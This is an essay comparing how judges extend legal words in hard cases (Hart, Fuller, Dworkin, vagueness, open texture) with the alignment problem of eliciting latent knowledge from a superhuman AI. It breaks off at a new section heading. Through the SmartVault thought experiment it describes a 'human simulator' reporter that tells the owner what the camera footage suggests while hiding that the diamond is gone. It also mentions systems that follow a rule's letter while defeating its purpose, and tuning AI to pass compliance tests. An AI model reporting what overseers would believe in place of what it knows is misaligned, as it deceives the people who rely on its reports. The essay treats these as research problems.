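# Judges, hard cases and AI: how far court practice can guide the extension of human concepts by a superhuman system

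## What do judges do in hard cases, and why compare an AI to them?

In legal theory, a hard case is one that existing rules and past decisions do not clearly settle. Many arise when a court has to apply an old legal word to something its authors never had in mind. Courts decide such cases all the time, and legal philosophers have argued for decades about how judges do it and how they should. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, have proposed court practice as a model for AI, since an AI system also has to apply human words to situations nobody wrote a rule for.

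The proposal is hardest to assess for a system that is far more capable than people and represents the world in terms unlike theirs. People would still ask it questions using their own concepts, and they could not check some of its answers. Training an AI to report what it represents as true, including what humans cannot check, is the problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Whether court practice can help with this depends largely on what judges do when the meaning of a word does not settle a case.

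### No vehicles in the park

The standard example is a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, observed that the rule plainly forbids cars, but asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate. He called the cases around this core the penumbra. They share some features with the standard car but lack others, and inventors and nature keep producing new ones.

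Logic does not help much in the penumbra. "No vehicle may enter; this is a vehicle; so this may not enter" is a valid argument, but the dispute is about whether this is a vehicle. Somebody has to decide that and take responsibility for the practical consequences.

Hart later called this feature of language open texture, meaning that a concept that is clear in ordinary cases can have no settled application to an unforeseen one. Thornton explains in *Closing In on Open Texture* that the phrase began as a translation of the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. Open texture covers more than present vagueness, because a doubtful case may later arise for a word that has none today.

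Even the core turned out to be open to dispute. Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart with the case of a Second World War military truck set on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), an article on the long history of Hart's example, adds an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. The ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications, while Fuller insisted that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

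Fuller's truck does not seem to establish anything that strong, because the rule still excludes an ordinary motorist who wants a short cut across the grass, and no court is needed to decide that. The truck does show that whether a word is clear depends on the usual circumstances being present. Hart came close to saying this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he describes the plain cases as the familiar ones, which recur in similar contexts and on which people generally agree.

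Even a better definition of "vehicle" would leave some cases in doubt. Suppose a court tries to build one from past cases. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a page of course material, gives a hypothetical in which all of those cases concerned things that people normally use on land, that have four wheels and that can carry a person. If the court makes those features the test, the rule will ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there. The town council can fix this by exempting wheelchairs and adding aircraft, but "aircraft" is another general word with its own penumbra, which may include drones and kites. Canons of interpretation, the maxims that lawyers use for reading statutes, have the same limit. Hart grants that they reduce doubt, but they cannot end it because they are themselves general rules in general words.

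Alexander Silverman discusses a computer program for the park ordinance that has the same problem. He concludes that further definition would reduce the open texture somewhat, but the program has no way to distinguish Fuller's monument from an ordinary vehicle. A programmer could add an entry for monuments, but someone would have to think of them first.

The remaining option is to fix the word's meaning in advance by picking some features of the plain case, declaring them necessary and sufficient, and applying them whatever happens. Hart concedes that this provides certainty. But the drafter then decides a range of future cases without knowing what they will be, and later judges must reach results that defeat the rule's purpose.

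Hart traces this to two handicaps that better drafting cannot remove. The first is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and every way they could combine, a legislature could settle everything in advance. The second is indeterminacy of aim, which he illustrates with an electrically propelled toy car. When the council banned vehicles from the park, it decided that quiet was worth excluding cars and buses, but not whether it was worth disappointing children with toy cars, because nobody had raised the matter. On Hart's account, whoever rules on the toy car therefore makes the aim more definite, and in doing so settles something about what "vehicle" means in this rule.

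Hart treats the two handicaps as connected, since people leave their aims unsettled partly because they cannot anticipate the cases. An AI that forecasts far better than any legislature might overcome much of the ignorance of fact without settling the aims. It might list a million varieties of toy car before anyone builds them, but somebody would still have to decide which ones to allow in the park.

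### How a ruling becomes a precedent

COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, tells the park story from a visitor's point of view. She arrives at the gate by scooter, reads the sign and wonders whether the ban applies to her. She decides that it probably covers only things that might endanger passers-by, such as cars and motorcycles, so she rides in, and a police officer fines her.

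Suppose she takes the fine to court. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives a picture of adjudication, simplified on purpose, that supplies the next steps:

1. The judge works out the legal question, here whether a scooter is a vehicle for the purposes of this rule.
2. She reads the rule and then the past decisions, and looks for the pattern behind them. Say that one court kept out a moped and another let in a pram.
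3. She extends the pattern to the scooter. But "no engines" fits both earlier decisions, and so does "nothing fast enough to hurt someone". For a fast scooter without an engine they give opposite answers.
4. She chooses between them by asking what is just, or what policy or principle supports.
5. She announces the result and writes down her reasons.

Her decision is then a precedent, a past decision that later judges must follow or explain why it doesn't apply. The judge who gets the first electric skateboard has to treat it like the scooter or say what makes it different. Caputo stresses that precedent matters because it binds judges even to some decisions they disagree with. It doesn't bind them absolutely, and he quotes the US Supreme Court, which called adherence to precedent "a norm but not an inexorable command".

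A precedent is a way of teaching by example, and an example doesn't settle which of its features matter. In Hart's illustration, a father who wants his son to behave properly in church can state a rule about hats, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. A boy who only watches has to work out whether he must use his left hand, move slowly or put the hat under the seat. In practice he manages because he already knows roughly what adults care about and what sort of occasion this is. Hart adds that a written rule differs from an example less than one would think. When it is doubtful whether an object counts as a "vehicle", the word mostly serves to point to the car as an example, and the judge has to ask whether the new object resembles a car closely enough in the respects that matter.

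### The vault and the two reporters

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a thought experiment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI operates it.

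Its central component is a predictor that takes in the camera stream and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans rate forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast video rates well.

Some action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the forecast video would still look perfect. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues are unhappy with that as a main defence because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and it leaves people adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

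The predictor must in some sense contain the missing fact, because it has to take a hijacking into account to forecast correctly what the hijacked camera will show. Their alternative is therefore to attach a reporter, a further output trained to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. Nobody can supply correct answers for the incomprehensible plans, so the training questions come from easy situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will continue to do so when the plans become too hard to follow.

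Christiano and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends probabilistically on some of the others. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position, but no variable for where the diamond is.

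A translation between the two is easy to write. Let *s*(x, y, z) be what the predictor has at a position and let *V* be the set of positions inside the vault. Then

*the diamond is in the vault if s(x, y, z) = diamond for some (x, y, z) in V.*

To put invented numbers on it, let the vault run from 0 to 10 metres in each direction, with the top of the pedestal at (5, 5, 1). On a quiet day the reporter loops over the positions in *V*, finds the diamond at (5, 5, 1) and answers yes. Under some elaborate plan the predictor has glass at (5, 5, 1) and the diamond at (340, 12, 1), down the street. The loop finds no diamond in *V*, and the answer is no, even though the camera will show something sparkling on the pedestal. The human never has to look at a coordinate. (The predictor deals in probabilities, so strictly the reporter would get a probability that the diamond is in *V*.)

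The example makes the reporter's task easier in two ways. First, it assumes that the predictor already stores "diamond" as one of its values. A predictor with a stranger ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, might store no such value, and the translating function would then be much longer, if there is one. This problem, called ontology mismatch, comes in several kinds. Second, the example assumes that *V* has sharp boundaries. If thieves wedge the diamond into a crack in the vault's outer wall, or grind it to powder on the floor, the predictor may have the right coordinates for every grain, but, as with the toy car, those facts won't settle whether "the diamond is in the vault". Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid such questions. They pick facts that they regard as straightforward, in the spirit of what they call narrow elicitation, which means asking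 only questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to a human who understood what had happened.

Even the straightforward questions are difficult, because two quite different reporters give the same answers throughout training. Like the loop, the direct translator maps the predictor's state into human concepts and answers from that. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The question in each row of the table is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

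| Situation | Camera shows | Predictor's state | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | diamond | diamond in vault | yes | yes |
| Training: open theft | bare pedestal | diamond gone | no | no |
| Training: clumsy tampering | an obvious fake picture | diamond gone | no | no |
| Later: flawless tampering | diamond | diamond gone | no | yes |

The training procedure scores a reporter only on the first three rows, so the direct translator scores no better than the human simulator. If the people who label the answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues claim only that this training doesn't rule out the human simulator, not that it will produce one. They keep looking because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

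### Who would be the judge?

The roles in the court and the vault correspond fairly well. Humans supply the concepts, as a legislature supplies "vehicle". The checked training answers correspond to precedents. The reporter corresponds to the judge, who has to extend the concept to a case that no earlier answer covers, and the predictor's state is something like the evidence file in front of her.

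Judges and the AI are most alike in step 3 above. The scooter judge had two patterns that fitted every past decision but gave different answers in the new case. After training, the reporter is in the same position, because "say where the diamond is" and "say where people would think it is" both fit every checked answer. Hart's boy in church is in that position too, because many rules are consistent with the hat removal he saw.

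After that the comparison fits less well. Both patterns the scooter judge chooses between are defensible readings of the rule, and reasonable judges might differ. The human simulator answers a different question rather than offering a rival reading of "the diamond is in the vault". It is like a court that gives up on the evidence and announces what most people believed after watching the footage. Its designers know which reporter they want but lack a way to get it. A reporter has to put the predictor's information into human words faithfully, and it also has to do something sensible when those words don't settle the matter. The comparison can easily confuse these two problems, and adjudication bears mostly on the second.

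The checked answers also offer less guidance than court precedents. A court's opinion sets out the facts in detail and gives reasons, and Caputo argues that even details that seem superfluous can help later judges find similarities and differences between cases. A training answer in the basic ELK scheme is only a yes or no. Humans also chose those questions because they were easy, whereas the precedents that lawyers argue over are mostly old hard cases.

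### The published case for the comparison

Caputo makes the most direct argument for treating alignment like adjudication. A judge extrapolates from past decisions, much as a language model does from its training data, and both sources often support more than one continuation, so something else has to determine the choice. People who write instructions for an AI also face both of Hart's handicaps. Caputo adds that the models are in a real sense already acting as judges, because they interpret language and decide between courses of action.

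Caputo applies this to Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic that trains a model with AI feedback guided by a written list of principles. Some of the principles are very broad. Researchers who tried a principle about doing what is good for humanity acknowledged that it left the interpretation to the AI. Caputo proposes using rules and examples together, as the law does. Developers would rank the principles, to guide the model when two conflict, and attach to each a set of approved applications in edge cases, which would fill in its open texture as precedents do. A language model would generate the edge cases, and members of the public would deliberate about them and record their reasons. Where people who start from different principles reach the same answer, that answer would become a fixed point for later analogies.

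This looks like a better way to give content to a word like "fair" than a one-line principle. Caputo offers no experiment, though, and says that only experiments can show which of his suggestions work. He also concedes the central problem, which is that any case resembles any other in endlessly many respects. A collection of decided cases therefore does not by itself determine which resemblances count, and without that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the collection. The boy in church used common sense to decide which ones counted. Caputo's best reply is that language models have learned what words mean from how people use them in public, and so seem able to take part in the human practice that gives the words their meaning. That may well be true of a system trained on human text, but the SmartVault's predictor learned from camera footage and action sequences, and nothing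 in that training guarantees that it will judge which resemblances matter as a human would.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a broader case in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey by seventeen researchers from law, computer science and neighbouring fields. They want AI systems to obey the content of the law, borrow its methods of interpretation, and use legal structures such as the duties of an agent as a blueprint. The methods of interpretation are the most relevant to hard cases. In one example, a system instructed to "respect privacy" is asked to unmask anonymous social media accounts using public information. To decide whether this would breach privacy, the system would look for similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose, as a judge would, rather than rely on its associations with the word "privacy".

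Kolt and colleagues give two reasons for drawing on the law in particular. First, legal rules in a democracy come out of public and accountable procedures, while companies write most of the specifications that AI systems now follow. Second, the law requires officials to give reasons. Kolt and colleagues suggest that this partly compensates for the public's inability to watch experts at work, and could do the same for AI systems whose workings people cannot follow.

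Requiring an AI to give reasons, as judges do, does not help much with ELK. Kolt and colleagues themselves note that current techniques for explaining an AI's output are often unreliable. Reasons also constrain a judge because other people can look at the same facts, whereas in ELK people see only the video. A human simulator would give whatever reasons a person watching the video would find convincing. It could say that the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal and that the doors stayed shut, even if the diamond were gone.

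Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a lower bound on safe behaviour and list many open questions. Law is ambiguous and contested, and concepts such as intent may not carry over to machines. A system might follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose, and developers might tune systems to do well on tests of legal compliance without improving the conduct the tests are meant to measure. AI systems that help to write or interpret laws would shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them.

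They also ask whether the approach can scale to superintelligence, and offer three grounds for optimism: the law has managed to govern ever more complex actors, such as multinational corporations and government bureaucracies; legal data and methods could scale along with AI; and advanced AI could itself help with the work. They call these hopeful predictions, which seems right. The record with corporations is the best evidence of the three, but it concerns organizations staffed by people. A judge who asks a company's officers whether the goods were in the warehouse can assume they mean the same thing by "warehouse" as she does.

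This is one of several things that courts can usually take for granted when they extend an old word to a new case:

- **Shared concepts.** Judges, legislators and the public agree on most of the plain cases, and on roughly which likenesses matter.
- **Review.** A higher court can reverse a ruling, and a legislature can often pass a statute to override it.
- **Legitimacy.** People accept that this body, by this procedure, may decide what the word will cover.
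- **Time.** Hard cases arrive one by one, and a line of precedent can grow slowly enough for people to notice where it is going.
- **Errors that can be borne.** If the judge was wrong about the scooter, somebody pays a fine she should not have paid, and the park is still there.

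## Is the answer to a hard case found or made?

When the judge rules that the scooter is a vehicle, she may be stating something that was already true of the park rule, or her ruling may make it true. The difference matters a great deal for ELK. If the diamond is wedged into a crack in the vault's outer wall, there may already be an answer to whether it is still in the vault, and a good reporter might find that answer in the predictor's state. But if nothing settles whether the crack counts as part of the vault, there is no latent knowledge to elicit. A reporter that says yes is then making a decision, which the owner will probably mistake for a fact.

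An answer is a report if it states what the system already represents as true, and a ruling if it settles how a concept will apply where that was still open. The aim of ELK is to get reports from the system.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a court has found an answer or made one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case of 1951. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The law made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice said that the regulations existed partly to protect road surfaces, which iron tyres could damage, and that the magistrates "ought to have found" that the coop was a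 vehicle. He spoke as if he were reporting an answer that already existed, and both courts evidently thought they were applying what Parliament had enacted.

### Hart: judges make law in the gaps

In Hart's view, the appeal court made some law that day. Caputo quotes him as saying that when the rules don't settle a case, a judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives". According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart also wrote that courts have a "rule-producing function" at the margin of rules, and that judges fill gaps in the law with a "limited law-creating discretion".

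Hart thinks judges have only limited discretion, even in hard cases. He contrasts law with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) describes the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick's account of the arguments that constrain judges. A ruling should not contradict binding rules, and it should fit the principles of the wider legal system. Often more than one ruling passes both tests, and the judge then compares the patterns of conduct that each would permit or forbid. Judges may weigh justice, common sense and convenience differently, and MacCormick thinks that reasonable people of good will can disagree at this level in ways that no argument resolves.

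This is good evidence for Hart, though not conclusive. If honest judges agree on the facts, have read the same cases and still disagree after every argument, it is hard to see what would make one of them right. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, accepts that courts often cannot decide a case by giving effect to what the law requires, but adds that judges have an independent duty to resolve the disputes the law leaves unresolved. So making an answer is part of a judge's job, though not part of a reporter's.

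Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, objected in *Hard Cases* (1975) that if judges make law, unelected officials are legislating, and the loser is penalised for breaking a duty that did not exist when he acted. Burr's act would have become an offence only after he committed it. A defender of Hart can admit that this is a real drawback and say that courts accept it because somebody has to decide. Flores's *H.L.A. Hart's "The Concept of Law" and the Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered* argues instead that Hart was wrong to treat discretion in hard cases as "interstitial" legislation, or lawmaking in the gaps between rules. Perhaps a judge can settle one dispute without laying down a rule, but this is less plausible for a reporter, because the same trained system will answer every similar question in the same way, and its first choice in effect becomes a general rule.

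### Dworkin and the superhuman judge

Dworkin held that even a hard case has a right answer, which the judge must find. *Law's Empire* (1986) attacks a view he attributed to Hart, that lawyers all share the same criteria for using legal words. On that view, Burr's guilt would depend on whether English speakers in 1951 were inclined to call a coop on wheels a vehicle. Anyone who disagreed would be using the word differently, and the dispute would be as silly as an argument about banks in which one person means savings banks and the other means riverbanks. But the magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice knew English equally well and had a real disagreement. Dworkin concluded that such disagreements are about which reading best serves the values behind the law.

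The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Hart's side can abandon that picture and lose little. A court can ask what Parliament did by passing a particular provision for a particular purpose, and people who understand every word of the provision can disagree about that too. This seems right, so Dworkin cannot use the argument about language to show that every case has a right answer. For that, he needs his account of how a judge should decide.

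The account features an imaginary judge, Hercules, who has superhuman skill, learning and patience. In Caputo's summary, he works roughly as follows:

1. He lists candidate theories of what the law is on the point, even before he reads the precedents.
2. He discards those that fail to match most of the important past decisions, and those that state no principle of justice.
3. He checks the rest against the community's whole network of political institutions and decisions.
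4. From the survivors he picks the theory that shows this record in the best light, judged by political morality.

In the case of Burr's coop, both "anything on wheels that a tractor pulls" and "only things built to carry people or goods" might survive the first three steps. A theory that counts chicken coops but not rabbit hutches might also fit every past decision, but Hercules drops it because it isn't based on a principle. He then has to weigh Parliament's aim of protecting the roads against the principle that criminal law should be clear about what it forbids.

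Hercules's skill gets him through a lot of reading, but it does not give him the standards he applies at step 4, which are his own sense of justice, his community's views about fairness, and his convictions about what to do when these conflict. Some of these standards enter as early as step 2. Caputo points out that Hercules rejects theories on moral grounds at that step, unlike a model that simply fits all its data. Dworkin's example of courtesy shows why he thought this necessary. Opposite gestures can be courteous in different settings, so a newcomer cannot learn from a list of courteous acts what courtesy requires next. People inside the practice work that out by asking what the practice is for.

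A system with Hercules's skill but none of his concepts could memorize every English judgment and perhaps predict how each judge would vote. But to decide which theory shows the law in the best light, it would need a standard of better and worse. If it used its own, the community's law would depend on values that nobody in the community holds. It could instead study the community's values from outside, as an anthropologist might, and calculate what Hercules would decide.

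The second option is much more attractive. The human simulator goes by what people can see, whereas a model of Hercules would start from all the facts, including where the diamond is, and work out what he would decide. Its answer would be a true report about Hercules if only one Hercules were possible. But Dworkin accepted that judges who follow his method will reach different answers, because they draw on their own convictions at the last step, and Caputo is unsure whether a court system staffed entirely by Herculeses would be consistent. Somebody therefore has to choose which Hercules to model, and that choice decides any case on which the candidates differ.

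Dworkin can say that disagreement proves nothing and that one Hercules is mistaken. That position is coherent, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it. Lucy discusses whether a person who makes an inaccurate statement owes a duty of care, outside any contract, to someone who relies on it and loses money. The English Court of Appeal said no in 1951, and for about a decade lawyers treated the matter as settled. In 1963 the House of Lords said yes. A follower of Hart can say that the Lords changed the law, a follower of Dworkin can say that they corrected an old mistake, and the text of the judgments fits both accounts. Lucy calls the right-answer claim perhaps the most controversial part of Dworkin's account, and notes that it does not seem to feature in his later work.

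Even if Dworkin is right, his view would help ELK less than one might hope. A right answer in his sense is the one that the best moral argument supports, even if nobody has worked it out yet. Forecasting video does not obviously require premises about justice, so the reporter would have to supply them. The owner would then receive the conclusion of the reporter's argument, which might be a good one, rather than knowledge the predictor already had.

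### A sharp line that nobody can see

Hard cases can also have right answers in a way that needs no moral theory. Suppose that driving on bald tyres counts as careless driving, and no law specifies how much tread makes a tyre bald. A new tyre is not bald, and removing one molecule of rubber from a tyre that is not bald does not make it bald. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, so nobody can break the rule by driving on bald tyres.

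Epistemicists avoid the paradox by rejecting the claim that removing one molecule never makes a tyre bald. Imagine a row of tyres from new to completely smooth, each with one molecule less than the one before. If every tyre is either bald or not, the last tyre that is not bald must stand next to the first one that is. On this view the boundary is sharp, and vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone looking at the last tyre before the boundary would be just as ready to say "not bald" about the next one, which is bald, so even if she is right about this one, she does not know it.

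Scott Soames's chapter *Vagueness and the Law* contrasts epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know, with the theory that vague words are only partly defined, so that in borderline cases there is no fact of the matter. The difference looks large for law, because if the epistemicists are right, a rule in vague words always has one correct application. One difficulty for epistemicism is that the way people use a word like "bald" does not seem precise enough to set an exact boundary. Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) holds instead that vagueness leaves the application of the law indeterminate in many cases.

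Many hard cases are hard for reasons other than a vague word. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), which Lucy uses as an example, a man had poisoned his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York law required courts to give effect to valid wills, but it also barred anyone from profiting from his own wrong. Defining every word in both rules precisely would not have settled which rule should give way.

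Epistemicism doesn't solve the problem for ELK either. If thieves grind the diamond down a little at a time, epistemicism implies that "the diamond is in the vault" stops being true at an exact grain. The predictor may accurately represent the position of every grain, but the people who label the training answers don't know which grain matters, so they cannot reward the reporter for getting it right. A superhuman system might conceivably have a narrower margin for error than people do, but nobody could check. An owner who gets a precise answer cannot tell whether the boundary was discovered or invented, and would do better to treat the answer as a ruling.

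### What Newton's "mass" can still say

A word with an unsettled meaning may still be useful for reporting. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked what Newtonian physicists referred to when they spoke of "mass". Relativity distinguishes rest mass (or proper mass), which is the same however fast a body moves, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's view is that there is no fact about which one the Newtonians' word refers to, and that it partially refers to both.

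A particle with a rest mass of 1 that moves at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Under relativity, in units where the speed of light is 1, its momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 and its kinetic energy is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. The table shows the results of reading "mass" as rest mass and as relativistic mass in some Newtonian sentences.

| Newtonian sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
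|---|---|---|
| Of two particles at this speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | true | true |
| The particle's momentum is its mass times its velocity | 0.6, so false | 0.75, so true |
| The particle's mass stayed the same as it sped up from rest | 1 to 1, so true | 1 to 1.25, so false |
| Its kinetic energy is half its mass times its velocity squared | 0.18, so false | 0.225, so false |

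The two middle rows show why Field did not want to choose between the two readings. Newton's statement about momentum fits relativistic mass, and his assumption that mass stays constant fits rest mass. But on either reading, the sentence in the first row is true and the one in the last row is false. According to a review of Field's collected papers, *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought this indeterminacy was compatible with a traditional correspondence theory, on which a sentence is true if it matches the world.

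This suggests that a reporter should work out the answer under every acceptable translation of the question into the predictor's terms. If the translations all give the same answer, it reports that answer. If they disagree, it says that the question needs a ruling. When the diamond is on its pedestal or down the street, the answer is the same whether or not the vault includes its outer wall, so the reporter can give it. When the diamond is in the crack, the translations disagree, and the owner has to decide what she means.

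The reporter also has to keep to one translation at a time. If it picked the most charitable reading of each sentence separately, it would agree that momentum is mass times velocity and also that mass stayed constant. Each is true on some reading, but no single reading makes both true, so a Newtonian who believed both answers would have a false picture of the particle. Under the rule, each sentence needs a ruling when asked alone, but the reporter can flatly deny that both are true.

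The choice between rest mass and relativistic mass usually makes no practical difference. For a car at 30 metres per second, the two differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion. Papineau (1996) argues that theoretical terms often have imprecise definitions, and that this is normally harmless. The imprecision makes a term's reference indeterminate only in special cases, and people then have to refine the definition. Physicists now mostly use "mass" for rest mass. That was a sensible decision, but a reader could not have found it by searching Newton's papers for a hidden distinction.

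### Who says which translations are acceptable?

The rule's weak point is the word "acceptable". One could argue that Newton meant rest mass, since he thought of mass as belonging to the body itself. If so, the other reading is not acceptable, and his sentence about momentum is false, with no ruling needed. So whoever decides which translations are acceptable also decides which answers count as reports.

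We can't draw up the list of acceptable translations from the checked training answers. One possible translation of "the diamond is in the vault" is "a person who watched the video would think that the diamond is in the vault". This is the human simulator's translation, and it agrees with every checked answer. If that makes it acceptable, the translations will disagree when flawless tampering hides a theft, and the reporter will flag the question as needing a ruling, although the diamond is plainly gone. The owner would at least know that something was odd, but she would get the same message about a diamond sitting harmlessly in a crack. She would get the message only if the list also contained the direct translator, which nobody knows how to train.

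A better criterion would require a translation to agree with what people would say if they understood what had happened. This excludes the human simulator, but people could apply the criterion only if they understood what had happened.

Physicists could compare the two readings of "mass" because they understood both Newton's theory and Einstein's. In the worst case for ELK, only the AI understands both its own ontology and ours. If it also proposes the translations, it can make a ruling look like a report of fact by leaving out an alternative. The owner can still rule that the outer wall counts as part of the vault without looking at any coordinates. That settles the case of the crack if the predictor stores positions, but if its ontology is stranger, "outer wall" needs translating too.

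### Beliefs and book reports

The predictor may not have a definite view of the situation, although the rule so far assumes that it does and that the only difficulty is putting that view into words. A system that guards a diamond might represent what the thief thinks is happening, what the guard thinks, and what a very well-informed observer would think. Or it might have several parts that model the world separately, with its overall view depending on all of them. A reporter could perfectly translate the observer's opinion, or the view of one part that was usually right in training, and still not report what the system as a whole relies on.

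Other beliefs may not be written down anywhere. A film rarely states how much time has passed between two scenes, but a viewer can tell from context, and we wouldn't say she made it up. A student who has skipped three chapters of a novel also infers what happened from context, and his book report may sound just as confident. People can tell the viewer's legitimate inference from the student's bluffing, but nobody knows how to tell the two apart inside a system whose representations they don't understand.

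Suppose the owner asks which door the thief used, but the predictor never worked this out because the forecast video did not depend on it. The reporter might answer "the side door" because thieves usually prefer side doors. "Side door" is not vague, and every reasonable translation of the question would agree, so the rule would count the answer as a report. But the answer is a guess, and the owner could not improve it by ruling on what her words mean.

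## How much do judges share with the people who wrote the law?

A judge can usually tell what a council meant by "vehicle" because she has crossed the same roads as the councillors, learned the word from the same sort of examples, and knows what people go to parks for. The comparison between courts and AI depends heavily on judges and lawmakers having much the same ontology. But people share less than they tend to think. For two centuries, for example, Australian courts decided questions about land without the concepts of the people who lived on it.

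### The toy car and the cat that came back to life

Waismann's examples of open texture were much stranger than Hart's. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes them from his 1945 paper "Verifiability". In one, someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later it grows gigantic, or it dies and revives in conditions where normal cats stay dead. Waismann asks whether we should call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. In another, a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new sort of radiation.

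In Hart's toy car example, everyone at the park gate knows what the toy is, how fast it goes and who is riding in it. They could all agree on a full description without using the word "vehicle". They doubt only whether the word on the sign covers the toy. Witnesses to the reviving cat could also agree on what they had seen, but they would no longer know what to expect of the animal. The word "cat" is useful because things that look and purr like cats also stay small and don't come back to life after they die. Shapiro and Roberts point out that speakers presuppose regularities like these, and that open texture can become evident when the presuppositions fail.

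Courts mostly deal with cases like the toy car, where everyone knows what the object is and the dispute is over whether a rule covers it. Nobody in either court doubted that Burr's chicken coop was a chicken coop. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable, not a fruit, for tax purposes. More botany would not have helped, because both sides knew what a tomato was. This is roughly what one would expect, since a court has to establish the facts before it applies a rule to them, and it gets the facts from witnesses in words that everyone in the room already understands.

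Technology sometimes brings a court closer to Waismann's cases. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. When these are different women, Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to the new circumstances. *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024) analyses a recent case in which the first court and the appeal court used contrasting notions of an algorithm. Even in these disputes, the two sides still share most of their ontology. People who disagree about who the mother is can still agree about who supplied the egg and who gave birth.

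When a new case turns up, a community can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". To do any of these sensibly, people have to notice which assumption behind the word has failed. Suppose the SmartVault's machinery dismantles the diamond and later rebuilds it from the same carbon atoms. The owner assumes that a diamond on a pedestal stays one object all night. Only the predictor has the information that this assumption has failed, so the owner will keep asking whether her diamond is in the vault without realizing that the question now needs a ruling.

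Science may resolve Waismann's cases. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so an odd form of radiation need not make anyone hesitate to call a substance gold. If a word like "gold" picks out a real division in nature, a better scientist, human or artificial, should find the same division, which would make translation between ontologies much easier. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that such words apply only in worlds sufficiently like ours, and that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while biologists group them with oranges. "Vehicle" and "vault" are more like the cook's categories, so better physics alone is unlikely to produce them.

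Scholars disagree about whether Hart meant the same thing by "open texture" as Waismann. Hart cites him in an endnote, but Thornton argues that the two wrote about different phenomena for different purposes. Waismann was attacking verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. He argued that no amount of looking and stroking conclusively verifies that there is a cat next door. Hart wanted to explain why courts have to make choices. Thornton thinks Hart's open texture is closer to what legal scholars generally call vagueness. He blames some of the confusion on the English phrase, which drops "of concepts" from the German and so is easy to apply to law as a whole. Schauer, whom Thornton quotes, also doubts that law has an open texture beyond that of the language it is written in.

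Thornton seems right about Hart's examples, because Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, and a council can deal with the toy car by adding "except toys" to the sign. Hart's argument from ignorance of fact is closer to Waismann, though, and the usual definition of open texture fits both the toy car and the cat. The difference matters for ELK because a judge faced with the toy car has to decide how to apply a word, while the SmartVault's owner may first need someone to tell her that the world no longer behaves as she assumed when she used the word.

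### What a contract leaves out

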